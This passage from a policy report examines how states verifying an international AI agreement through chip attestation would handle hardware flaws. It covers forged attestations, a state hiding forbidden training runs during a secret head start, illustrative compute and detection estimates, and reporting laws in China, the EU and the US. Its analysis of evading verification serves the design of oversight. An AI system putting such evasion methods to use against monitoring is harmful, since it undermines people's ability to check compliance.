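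Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, attacked AMD's system through its trusted security processor, again from software that the operator controls. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, found that the system could not guarantee integrity while simultaneous multithreading, a common performance feature, was on. States making an agreement meant to last several years should expect several flaws, some of which nobody can repair in chips already installed.

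### Four uses of a head start

No state has ever had a head start under an AI agreement, so the uses below are inferences from what the flaws make possible.

Most obviously, an inspected party that can forge attestations could report that its chips are answering customers' questions while using them to train a model that the agreement forbids. Once the flaw became public, the party would have to stop or find another way to hide the work, but it would keep whatever it had trained.

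A party could also use an exposure flaw to collect its rival's secrets. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes testing models inside enclaves. If the machines stood on one side's territory, that side could copy the other's model during a test. Secrets outside the agreement could be exposed too, because companies already put confidential data into enclaves in commercial data centres, and a state with access to those buildings could attack them there. It would benefit most by attacking before the rival's companies knew to move their data.

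A more defensible use of a head start is to secure one's own machines first. A government that knows about TEE.fail can move sensitive work into buildings it controls, restrict who may open the servers, and install a fix if one exists. None of this breaks the agreement, and most governments would regard it as their duty. But the rival's machines stay exposed in the meantime, so it could reasonably treat the delay in telling it as hostile. It would also be hard to tell whether the silence was defensive or meant to give a cheat more time.

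The last use is to hold the flaw back and publish it when the news would most damage the agreement, which requires no attack. A party that wanted to leave could announce that nobody could trust the evidence any more and accuse its rival of forging attestations for months. An innocent rival could clear itself only with other kinds of records. Even a flaw of little practical value to a cheat could serve this purpose if it sounded serious enough to the public.

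### How much computing a head start could hide

The following example is illustrative, and its inputs do not describe any real data centre. Suppose an inspected party diverts 100,000 chips to a forbidden training run. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of an H100 at the precision commonly used for training, and the run uses 40% of that capacity. Together the chips perform

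100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second,

or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day. They would pass 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, in three days. They would take 29 days to reach 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that the government has since revoked.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training runs, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. These are outside estimates, since the companies rarely publish the figures. The diverted chips would perform as many operations as GPT-4's training in six days and as many as Grok 4's in 145 days. Both periods are well short of the 223 days for which Intel and others kept Foreshadow secret.

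The calculation so far assumes that nobody notices the diversion. Suppose instead that checks that do not depend on attestation, such as inspectors, informants and power meters, together have a 2% chance of catching it on any given day. The chance that it goes undetected for *n* days is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of detection within *n* days is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The table also shows results for a daily chance of only 0.5%.

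| Length of head start | Operations if nobody notices | Chance of detection at 2% a day | Chance of detection at 0.5% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 45% | 14% |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 84% | 36% |
| 223 days | 7.7 × 10²⁶ | 99% | 67% |

A long head start is worth less than its length suggests if the cheat has a 2% chance of being caught each day. If detection ends the run, the run lasts about 42 days on average with a 90-day head start and about 49 days with a 223-day one. The extra 133 days of secrecy add only about a week of computing on average, because the cheat has usually been caught by day 90. At a 0.5% daily chance, the same extension adds about two months. Independent checks therefore make a long embargo less dangerous, as well as catching cheats.

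The checks are much less likely to catch a cheat in the first few weeks. Even with a 2% chance of detection each day, a cheat has a better than even chance of reaching 10²⁶ operations unnoticed. For the other side to have a 90% chance of catching it before then, the daily chance of detection would need to be about 7.6%.

The fixed daily chance of detection is the weakest part of the example. Nobody has measured such a rate for any AI agreement, and real checks would not give the same independent chance each day. An inspector who visits every 60 days may catch nothing on the 59 days between visits. If none of the checks cover the place where the cheat is operating, the chance of detection may stay close to zero however long the cheating continues. Detection also depends on the size of the operation. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheat could spread a large run across many sites with perhaps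 5,000 chips each. One such site would produce only about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 223 days, but it would probably need fewer accomplices and be easier to hide than a larger one. The head start could also end at any point if someone else discovered the same flaw.

### Whether a sound design already allows for broken chips

One could object that this matters only to a badly designed agreement. People who have studied the problem know that a state can probably break chips in its own possession. A sound agreement would assume that it already has, so news of another flaw would change little.

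The main proposals do make something close to this assumption. Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine evasion attempts by the most advanced states, and doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against them. They argue that physical access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They also suggest limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but a slow external one, which would be enough for answering questions in text but too slow for joining a large training run. Inspectors could check this with access to the building, without seeing anyone's code or relying on signatures from the chips.

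*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. One layer consists of security features built into AI chips, including attestation. Two others use separate devices, either to intercept data passing between chips or to measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of the on-chip layer, and accept that states may have to replace insecure chips. In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues likewise favour purpose-built hardware over today's chips.

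For forgery, the objection is partly right. If the five other layers work, a forged attestation may gain a cheat very little. But Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could get around both the on-chip layer and the separate devices until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. The three layers closest to ready depend on people, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three unclear. Whether whistleblowing works, for example, depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. An agreement signed soon would have attestation, because the features are already in the chips, and a set of human checks whose daily chance of success nobody knows. A head start on forgery would be worth most under an agreement like that.

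Attestation would probably remain important even after the other layers were built, though on fewer machines. Whoever receives readings from a network tap or power meter needs to know that they came from the real device running the agreed software. Unless an inspector collects the readings in person, the device has to sign them with a key stored inside it. Better designs could protect that key. Scher and Thiergart describe enclosures that destroy a chip if they detect tampering, and Baker and colleagues want small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. But if these devices were checking thousands of ordinary chips, a flaw in one device model could be worth more to a cheat than a flaw in the chips themselves.

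The layers might also share parts. Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent", which is a reasonable aim, but commercial pressure would push designers towards the same few processors. If the computer analysing the power readings protected its work with TDX, someone who could carry out TEE.fail might forge that layer's results as well as the on-chip layer's. The daily chance of detection in the example would then fall just as the attestations failed. Parties could reduce this risk by requiring different manufacturers for different layers, and anyone assessing a flaw should ask which other checks run on the affected hardware.

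The objection is weakest when a flaw exposes secrets. Extra layers help detect cheating because one can succeed where another fails, but every enclave that holds a rival's model is another place from which someone might steal it. A whistleblower may report the theft, but the thief still keeps the information. The first party to learn of such a flaw can therefore gain a great deal, even under an agreement whose checks would have detected any forbidden training run within days.

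## Which governments must be told by law

When Intel, AMD and Arm learned of Meltdown and Spectre in 2017, they decided for themselves which governments to warn. Since then China and the European Union have adopted rules that make some companies report flaws to the state, and the United States has restricted what companies may send to certain foreign governments. The finder of a flaw in attestation can still choose whom to tell first, but that recipient may be legally required to tell a government, sometimes within two days.

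### Who must report in China

China's rules on security flaws in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued them jointly with the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, includes a machine translation of the full text. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a guide to Chinese practice, still treats the rules as current law. The rules cover hardware as well as software, so a server processor would presumably count.

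Companies that provide products have the strictest duty. A provider that discovers or learns of a flaw in its product must report it to an MIIT database within two days, even if there is no fix yet. The report must name the product, model and version, and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, the harm it could do and how widely it applies. If the flaw is in another company's component, the provider must also tell that company immediately.

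Lawyers disagree about whether network operators, a category that covers almost any company in China with a website, must report flaws. The article on operators in the 2021 rules requires them to verify and repair flaws but does not mention reporting. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, list no reporting duty for operators, and Linklaters' law firm commentary, *US-China Tech*, also finds no hard obligation. Yin and colleagues, however, say operators must also report to MIIT within two days. The wording of the rules favours the narrower reading, but Yin and colleagues also cite China's Cybersecurity Law, which they say requires operators to report flaws to the authorities.

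The rules encourage researchers to report flaws but do not expressly require it. People and organisations that look for flaws may not publish them before the provider has a fix, unless the ministries approve. They also may not give unpublished details to "overseas organizations or individuals other than network product providers", in the wording of The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. A researcher in Shanghai who broke the attestation of an American chip could therefore lawfully tell its American maker, but not CERT/CC, a European university or a foreign treaty inspector.

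Linklaters thinks the rules cover the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign groups but not companies registered abroad. On that reading, an American chipmaker that learns of a flaw in California has no duty under the rules, while its subsidiary in Beijing may have two days to report the flaw after learning of it. The rules do not specify whether a subsidiary "learns" of a flaw when its parent does. A company worried about this could keep its Chinese staff out of the repair work, though this would cause problems if those staff support the affected customers.

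Duan and Xie put the fine for a provider that refuses to comply at 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, roughly $7,000 to $70,000. China amended the underlying Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2025), so these figures may be out of date. A large company would probably worry more about the ministry's displeasure than about the fine.

### From the ministry to the security services

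The official purpose of the rules is defensive. Under their first article, they are meant to regulate how people find, report, repair and publish flaws, and to prevent risks to network security. MIIT described its 2019 draft similarly, as a way to ensure prompt patching and raise the standard of protection, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2019).

The text also requires MIIT's database to pass the reports to a Ministry of Public Security centre and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. It does not require anyone to give them to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. The case that the MSS gets them anyway comes mostly from *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a second Atlantic Council report, which traced the databases and their members.

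CNCERT/CC runs its own database and shares the contents with partner organisations. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, a contractor to the Chinese military and a university centre that researches "attack and defense". They conclude that flaws reported to MIIT can reach organisations that hack for the state.

Each step has some documentary support, but nobody has traced an individual report from a company to the MSS. Cary and Del Rosso could not see the inner workings of MIIT's platform, because only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can use it, and they could not establish which users can read which reports. They cite a 2022 report in which Microsoft called the rules a "likely" cause of increased use of unpublished flaws by hackers based in China. They also concede that less than a year of data is too little to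 show a trend.

An older database, which the MSS runs and companies contribute to voluntarily, gave them firmer grounds for suspicion. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that this database had held back serious flaws, apparently so that state hackers could use them first. According to Recorded Future's *China’s Cybersecurity Law Gives the Ministry of State Security Unprecedented New Powers*, the 2021 rules name several databases to which researchers are encouraged, but not required, to report flaws, including one at an evaluation centre that the MSS runs.

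Cary and Del Rosso also found that CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If MIIT were telling manufacturers about the flaws it received, they would presumably release fixes, and the database would then publish the flaws. One foreign manufacturer also said that it was sending its own flaws to MIIT and getting none back, while reports from Chinese researchers had fallen sharply. This is the account of a single unnamed company, and the fall in publication could partly reflect delays as the new system replaced the old one. Cary and Del Rosso also describe a plausible defensive use for the database, since security companies with access to it could learn to detect attacks before a fix existed.

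MIIT is the more certain problem for an agreement between rivals. It is part of the Chinese government, so if China's chips were under inspection, a report to MIIT would give the inspected party a head start whether or not the MSS ever saw it.

### The penalty over Log4j

In the best-known case of a Chinese company getting into trouble for reporting a flaw late, the company had followed ordinary disclosure practice. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. It is free logging software that an enormous number of programs contain. About two weeks later, Chen warned the volunteers that people were already discussing the flaw online.

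In December MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership that shares information about cyber threats. Alibaba said this was because it had not told the ministry promptly. Scott and colleagues could not determine whether MIIT had relied on the 2021 rules or on a clause in its contract with Alibaba. An anonymous source told them the contract was more likely, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the same.

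The legal basis affects what other companies should expect. Alibaba did not make Log4j, so the two-day reporting duty applied only if Alibaba's own products contained the faulty code or if the duty also covers operators. If MIIT acted under the contract, the case is weak evidence of how it reads the rules. In either case, a Chinese cloud company that now learns of a serious flaw in someone else's processor has a strong reason to tell the ministry, even if it is unsure whether the law requires it.

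Scott and colleagues also counted the flaws Chinese researchers reported to major software makers before and after the rules, to see whether the rules had a wider effect on researchers. They found national regulations sometimes reduce such reports, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than they had expected. It is too early to assume that Chinese researchers have stopped telling foreign manufacturers about flaws.

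### Europe's duty to report exploited flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Under the adopted text, its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other requirements. They also cover products already on the market, which would include chips that operators installed years earlier.

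A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product once it becomes aware that attackers are actively exploiting it. It has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. All three go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team, normally in the member state where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment. That team then passes the information to its counterparts in other affected member states, though it can delay this on security grounds. The manufacturer must also inform the affected users.

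The word "exploited" excludes most of the flaws discussed so far. Researchers discovered Foreshadow, TEE.fail and FABRICKED by attacking machines in order to report what they found, and under the Act's recitals, flaws found through good-faith research should not trigger the duty. If a European university broke a chip's attestation and reported the flaw to the manufacturer, no EU government would have a right to be told before publication.

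The duty might not apply even if a state were using the flaw to cheat on an agreement. The Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a malicious actor has used in a system "without permission of the system owner", and an inspected party that extracts keys from its own chips is the owner. This is an inference from the definition and no court has considered it, but the drafters were clearly thinking of intruders. A related duty covers severe incidents that affect a product's security, so a manufacturer would probably have to report the theft of root keys from its own network.

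### American limits on what companies may send

US law restricts exports of "cybersecurity items", which are mainly tools for hacking computers and the technology for developing such tools. An exception lets companies export many of them without a licence. The exception does not extend to government users in many countries, including China, according to the August 2026 version of *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, an unofficial but continuously updated online edition of US regulations. This restriction also applies to activities related to "vulnerability disclosure".

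Linklaters read the rule as a near-ban, under which an American company would need a licence before telling any partly state-owned Chinese business partner about a flaw. Microsoft complained during the consultation that the licensing requirements would "chill collaboration", because exporters would have to check each contact for government ties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that wrote the rule, rejected Microsoft's proposed changes.

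But BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) describe a much narrower restriction. Technical information shared to disclose a flaw is not a cybersecurity item, so it does not need the exception. Published information falls outside the export rules. The remaining restrictions mainly cover software and equipment for controlling or delivering attacks, and private companies in China can receive even those for the purpose of disclosure. The current text still refers to the exclusion for technical information, so the agency's reading is the safer guide.

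BIS deliberately excludes technology that people exchange to disclose flaws from its export controls. A 2015 proposal drew almost 300 comments, which raised substantial concerns about its effect on legitimate security research (BIS, 2022). In 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to the exclusion, and BIS then adopted it.

The exemption for vulnerability disclosure in US export rules may not cover disclosures under a treaty, however. The rules define vulnerability disclosure as communication with people responsible for repairing a flaw or coordinating its repair. A foreign inspectorate that only needs to know whether its evidence is reliable does neither. Simply warning that one chip model's attestations can no longer be trusted would probably not disclose any controlled technology. But a rival government would want to check the claim,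 and the details it needed might require a licence. This is an interpretation of the definition, and BIS has not had to rule on such a case.

A separate restriction covers recipients on the US Entity List. Companies need a licence to send them almost anything covered by US export rules, and BIS says the disclosure exclusion does not change this. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. A standing exception from 2020 allows some disclosure to Huawei about flaws in its existing networks and equipment, but it might not cover a flaw in a new AI chip.

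### No general American duty to report

In 2018 Senator Hassan suggested requiring government suppliers to notify DHS of flaws, but this does not appear to have become a general rule. A 2020 law made suppliers of some internet-connected devices follow federal guidelines on handling reports of flaws. A 2022 law directed the government to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it covers attacks, not newly found flaws. Cary and Del Rosso described the American system in 2023 as voluntary.

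They also argued against changing it. In their view, requiring companies to tell Washington whatever they tell Beijing would achieve nothing, because the US government cannot defend private networks and manufacturers repair most flaws quickly. They cite an average of nine days between report and fix in 2018 and 2019. This argument is reasonable for ordinary software but would not apply well to attestation. Processor makers took seven months to address Meltdown and Foreshadow, and they have no plans to fix the flaws behind some of the 2025 attacks. A government relying on attestation could also act on a warning without defending any network, by refusing the chips' statements and sending inspectors.

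The US government has a procedure for flaws that its agencies discover or acquire, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter published in November 2017, an agency submits a flaw unknown to the manufacturer to a board of civilian, military and intelligence agencies. The board weighs the harm to people who use the product against the flaw's value for spying, military operations or law enforcement. It is expected to choose disclosure in most cases, but it can keep a flaw secret, and must then reconsider periodically. Executive policy governs the process, though Congress requires regular reports. The intelligence agencies reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through it in 2023, including 10 that had gone through the process in earlier years.

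The charter also directs agencies to consider how foreign relations would suffer if the government's knowledge of a flaw came out. This is the closest it comes to an arms control agreement. If the NSA found a way to forge attestations from chips that both Washington and Beijing relied on, the board could disclose the flaw or keep it secret to read data inside Chinese enclaves, and China would have no way to know which. The charter imposes no duty on companies or universities, and it exempts flaws that agencies hold under confidentiality agreements with private or foreign partners.

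### A European university breaks an American chip

Suppose a university in the EU finds a way to forge attestations from an AI chip. An American company designed the chip, a Taiwanese foundry made it, and data centres in the United States and China use it. The attack has worked only in the laboratory. The table shows how the rules would apply to each organisation that might learn of the flaw. No such case has arisen, so the table is based on a reading of the rules.

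| Who knows | Whom it must tell, and when | Whom it may not tell |
|---|---|---|
| The university | Nobody, under the rules above | No named recipient, though European export rules could restrict sending some attack tools abroad |
| The American designer | No government, unless attackers exploit the flaw; then an EU response team and ENISA within 24 hours | Entity List companies, without a licence; Chinese government bodies, if it wants to send restricted tools |
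| The designer's Chinese subsidiary, if it provides the chip | MIIT, within two days of learning | Foreign bodies other than the chip's maker, if the subsidiary counts as a finder or collector of flaws |
| A Chinese server maker | MIIT, within two days; the designer, immediately | As for the subsidiary |
| A Chinese cloud company | Disputed: possibly MIIT, within two days | As for the subsidiary |
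| The Taiwanese foundry | Nobody, under the rules above | Nobody specific |

National laws could add to this list. Belgium, for example, protects researchers from prosecution for some kinds of unauthorised testing if they report what they find to its national cybersecurity centre. A university that had bought the chip and tested it on its own premises would probably not need that protection.

Manufacture in Taiwan matters very little, because a repair needs the foundry's help only if the fault arose in production. The United States does treat Taiwan more leniently than China. Mayer Brown (2022) lists Taiwan, along with Cyprus and Israel, in both the restricted group and a more favoured one, so an American company may send restricted tools to Taiwan's national response team to help with a repair.

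The order of events depends almost entirely on when the designer tells its Chinese customers. Say the university reports the flaw on 1 March, and on 1 May the designer briefs server makers in both countries so that they can test a fix. The Chinese server maker must report to MIIT by 3 May. If the flaw becomes public on 1 September, the Chinese government will have known for 121 days. The US government may have heard nothing, because neither the designer nor the American server maker had to tell it. The designer could still tell it voluntarily, as Arm did with Variant 4.

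A university in Beijing that broke the same chip could tell the American designer, and the rules would encourage it to tell MIIT too, but it could not tell the US government or an international inspectorate outside China. If the two governments wanted researchers to report flaws to a joint body, China would have to exempt that body from the ban or place an office for it inside the country. None of the laws in the three jurisdictions gives a relying party a right to be told about a flaw.

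### The Meltdown notices under today's rules

In 2017 Lenovo could say that a non-disclosure agreement protected what Intel had told it. If Intel sent the same notice today, Lenovo would probably have to report it, because Lenovo provides computers in China and the duty applies to flaws a provider "learns" of as well as those it discovers. The rules also expressly mention faulty components from other companies. A non-disclosure agreement with Intel would be unlikely to excuse Lenovo from the ministry's regulation.

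Lenovo also has large operations in the United States. If Intel briefed only Lenovo's engineers in North Carolina, the company could argue that its Chinese business had not yet learned of the flaw. It is unclear whether MIIT would accept that argument, and few Chinese companies would want to rely on it.

Alibaba's legal duty to report the flaw depends on whether it would learn of it as a provider or as an operator. It is a provider of the cloud software it sells, but a processor flaw would affect it mainly as an operator, because it owns a great many servers. Duan and Xie read the law as requiring an operator only to verify and repair the flaw, while Yin and colleagues read it as also requiring a report within two days. After the Log4j suspension, Alibaba would very likely report under either reading.

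The companies never published the dates that would show how much earlier the government would have known in 2017 had the 2021 rules applied. If Huawei was among the partners that Arm told by 11 June, MIIT could have had a report by 13 June, 204 days before the public knew. If Huawei or Lenovo heard only in the last week of December, the ministry would have known a few days before the public.

The ministry also might not have received everything it needed to exploit the flaw. The rules require a report of the flaw's technical characteristics, not a working attack. A computer maker that is only testing a patch may know little about how the attack works, and Intel could try to withhold those details. But even a vague report would help a capable team by showing it which part of the processor to examine. In late 2017, unexplained changes to Linux were enough to start the Graz researchers looking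 for the flaw that became known as Meltdown.

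## Choosing who is told first

Reporting laws narrow the choice of a first recipient without settling it. A European university that can forge a chip's attestations may write first to the chipmaker, to a government, to an independent body or to the whole world. An agreement between rivals could ask finders to follow any of six orders of notice:

- the chipmaker and then its large customers
- the chipmaker's home government
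- the relying party before the inspected party
- both states at the same moment
- a neutral technical body
- everyone at once, through publication

The order in which parties are told about a flaw affects how quickly it is repaired, who gets a head start and for how long, how likely the secret is to leak, and whether everyone involved can obey the reporting laws. It also affects whether finders report at all, since a finder who distrusts the first recipient can stay silent or sell the flaw. None of these orders has been tried under an agreement, so their likely effects there are inferred from commercial disclosure.

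### The chipmaker and then its large customers

Most finders would tell the chipmaker first, because only the chipmaker can repair the flaw at its source. Large customers usually come next, and the repair of Meltdown and Spectre shows why. SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) describes a 2018 conference panel where staff from Google, Microsoft and the Linux company Red Hat recalled several delays caused by telling too few people. The chipmakers assumed that Project Zero had told the rest of Google, so Google's incident response team did not hear until mid-July, 45 days after the first report. The repair effort did not include web browsers until late October, when Microsoft showed that the flaws could be used against them. Red Hat received no official notice until the end of November.

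The chipmaker decides who else learns of a flaw early, and its customers may include the inspected party. Matt Linton of Google told the panel that the chipmakers "owned the embargo". Under an agreement between rival states, when each state heard would then depend on a company's list of customers and suppliers. MeriTalk reported that Senator Thune worried about Huawei's ties to the Chinese government but conceded that its early notice about Meltdown was "perhaps necessary". The number of people who know also grows quickly. Eric Doerr of Microsoft said that thousands of people had worked on the repair, and he was shocked that the secret lasted as long as it did.

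A chipmaker could answer that it need not tell every customer everything. Linton said Google tries to choose recipients by objective criteria, which for Meltdown and Spectre meant chip designers and maintainers of the affected layers of software. Christopher Robinson of Red Hat added that some recipients can do their part without the full details. A server maker testing new firmware has to check that its machines still start, but it may not need to know how to extract a key. Withholding details would work best for a flaw that the chipmaker can fix alone. Operating system makers had to write much of the Meltdown fix, and could hardly have done so without understanding the attack.

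### The chipmaker's home government

Manion told the Senate that the wait before DHS heard about Meltdown was "probably too long", according to Nextgov. Senator Cory Gardner pointed out at the same hearing that the government was buying insecure devices at the time. An early warning would at least let a government consider the flaw when buying computers. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Beyond Spectre* that governments also sometimes need to know early because an attack could affect national infrastructure.

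An agreement that relied on chip attestation would strengthen the case for telling governments about flaws. The makers of the chips that researchers broke in 2025 declined to repair them, but a government whose security depended on those chips could pay for a new design or pressure the makers to produce one.

Intel saw no need to tell the US authorities about Meltdown because hackers had not exploited it, according to ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. Whether a flaw has been exploited would be a poor test for disclosing attestation flaws, because a state that forged statements on its own machines would report no break-in, and its logs would probably show nothing.

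The objection to telling the home government is that it might use the flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Improving Hardware Component Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that governments may use an unrepaired flaw as a weapon against their adversaries, and that telling one government "inevitably creates pressure to disclose to others". It advises hardware makers to treat governments like any other outsider and not to give them early notice routinely unless they are helping with the repair.

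Under an agreement, the rival would also know who was told first. If Chinese data centres used American chips and every report went to Washington first, Beijing would have to assume that Washington usually knew of at least one unfixed flaw. It could reasonably refuse to keep secrets in the enclaves or to use the chips at all.

Manion suggested that companies could choose governments they trust to keep the embargo and use the information only for defence. This addresses the risk of leaks but does not reassure the rival, which has no reason to share an American company's trust in the American government. Foreign researchers who find flaws may not trust it either. One in Geneva might prefer not to send it the details, and one in Beijing could not lawfully do so.

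### The relying party before the inspected party

Only the inspected party can use forged attestations to hide its own violations. If the relying party hears first, it can send inspectors, ask for power records and re-examine old attestations before the inspected party knows anything is wrong. Of the six orders, only this one would give a head start that helps catch a cheat, provided the cheat had not already found the flaw.

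Telling the relying party first could fail when the chips need repair. Someone has to install new firmware on machines that the inspected party holds, and one of the inspected party's own companies may have to write it. The relying party cannot test a fix on those machines without asking the inspected party. Until it asks, ordinary criminals can also exploit the flaw, which puts commercial customers who have no part in the agreement at risk.

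The relying party might also give the secret away by acting on it. If inspectors who normally come every two months came twice in one week and paid close attention to the memory slots, the engineers on site would know where to look for a flaw. Clues not much stronger than these helped the Graz researchers find Meltdown.

Another problem is that the relying party may gain by keeping quiet about a flaw that exposes data. If it hosts the enclaves in which the two sides test their models, it could copy its rival's model while it keeps the warning to itself. If the attack needs only software, it could also use the attack against the rival's companies on any shared machines they rent.

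Supporters of this order could limit it to forgery flaws and to a lead of a few days. That would be long enough to send inspectors who already come at random times, and it would leave less time for theft. But the finder would have to classify the flaw correctly at the start, and a flaw that looked like pure forgery could turn out within days to be something else. AMD and the FABRICKED paper disagreed about whether the attack exposed data at all, even after months of work on it.

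Chinese and American rules could stop some researchers and companies from sending details of a flaw to a foreign government. Many university researchers would also hesitate to tell a foreign government before telling the company whose product they had broken.

### Both states at the same moment

If the finder tells both states together, neither can accuse the finder of taking sides. Each government also knows that the other knows, so the relying party can openly ask for extra inspections and the inspected party can openly start repairs. Linton recommended telling each recipient who else has been told, which would be easy in a notice addressed to both. If one state had already found the flaw and kept quiet, it would lose the advantage of knowing first.

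The same message can still help one state much more than the other. Suppose that a flaw allows forgery and that both states want to cheat. State A has 400,000 affected chips, and its engineers need 20 days to turn the report into a working attack. State B has 100,000 affected chips, and its engineers need 60 days. Each state can forge attestations from the day its attack works until interim measures begin. These measures replace or supplement attestation until the flaw is repaired. The table shows how much computing each state could hide, at the speed assumed in the earlier example of a diverted training run. The figures are illustrative and assume that nobody notices the forgery.

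| Days from notice to interim measures | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70 days of forgery, 9.7 × 10²⁶ operations | 30 days of forgery, 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations |
| 45 | 25 days of forgery, 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations | None |
| 20 | None | None |

After 90 days, State A has hidden more than nine times as much computing as State B. A factor of four comes from its larger stock of chips and the rest from its faster engineers. Shortening the period to 45 days removes almost two thirds of State A's gain and all of State B's, so all the remaining gain is State A's. To prevent both states from gaining anything, the interim measures must begin before the faster one has a working attack. Nobody outside that state would know how long it needed, and a team that had already built tools for a similar flaw might need only a few days.

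If one state is home to the chip's designer, it can also ask the designer's engineers to explain the flaw, while its rival has only the written notice. If the flaw exposes data, having many affected chips can make a state more vulnerable, because more of its secrets are on them. The state with better engineers would still be better able to steal the other's data.

Even if one state can make more use of the notice than the other, telling both at once is probably less dangerous than leaving a period in which only one knows. A state that has been warned can at least stop trusting the attestations. The sender could also reduce the inequality by naming the affected chip but not the method of exploiting the flaw, though this would slow both states down and would not make their engineers equally capable.

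Leaks are harder to punish when the recipients are states. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law wants companies to face consequences if they break an embargo, and a chipmaker can drop a careless customer from its next notice. But if it dropped one of the two states, the other would learn of the next flaw first, which simultaneous notice was meant to prevent.

### A neutral technical body

If neither the states nor a chipmaker should choose who hears first, a body that both states accept could do it. It would receive the report, confirm the flaw, work with the chipmaker on a repair and warn both states at the same time. Finders already know this kind of arrangement, because coordinators such as CERT/CC handle reports that involve many companies.

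CERT/CC would not count as neutral between Washington and Beijing. Manion testified that it is part of a research centre sponsored by the US Department of Defense. CERT/CC belongs to a loose network with coordinators in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands, but each has ties to its own government, and all three countries are US allies.

Manion suggested several ways to build on this network to the Senate. The coordinators could organise themselves more formally. National response teams could agree on common rules for embargoes and information sharing, although he warned that involving governments might put companies off. The work could also go to a non-governmental organisation or a business that was "sufficiently independent of any one government". He doubted that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every case involving many companies. This concern applies less to an AI agreement,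 because a body covering only a few chip models would handle far fewer reports.

A neutral body could leave the engineering to the companies and control only what the two states hear, and when. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2018 set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University, quotes Microsoft as saying that one organisation can talk to each company separately in simple cases, but that the companies need to talk directly to one another in complicated ones such as Meltdown. Doerr told the 2018 panel that collaboration improved enormously once the companies had met in person that November.

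The body would also have to convince two suspicious governments that a flaw was real without teaching them how to use it. This may be possible for a flaw that lets someone forge attestations. Each government chooses a random challenge number and a random software fingerprint, and the body returns an attestation that contains both and carries a valid signature. Nobody can write a program to match a fingerprint chosen at random, so a sound chip could not have produced that attestation. This idea follows from how attestation works, but it is untested. A government might also suspect that the chipmaker signed the attestation, because the chipmaker controls the certificates.

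The most serious weakness of a neutral body is that it must obey the law of the country where it is based. In September 2019 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a global association whose members share information about threats, suspended Huawei. FIRST had 492 teams in 92 countries at the time, according to FierceTelecom. Huawei lost access to FIRST's specialist discussion groups and to an automated system for sharing malware information. FIRST said that it regretted the suspension and that changes to US export rules had forced it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2019), it was unclear whether the information members shared could count as a restricted export.

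FIRST called the suspension temporary and said it would work with Huawei and the US government to resolve it. Seven years later, Huawei's product security team still appears to be outside FIRST. Its entry in Trusted Introducer, a directory of security teams, was last changed in August 2026 and lists it as "No Member since 02 Sep 2019". The entry also shows that in 2021 the team joined a different group, which covers African and Islamic countries. FIRST is a forum for discussion and does not decide who hears about each flaw, so the case is only a partial precedent. But it shows that one country's law can lead an association with members around the world to exclude a member it wants to keep.

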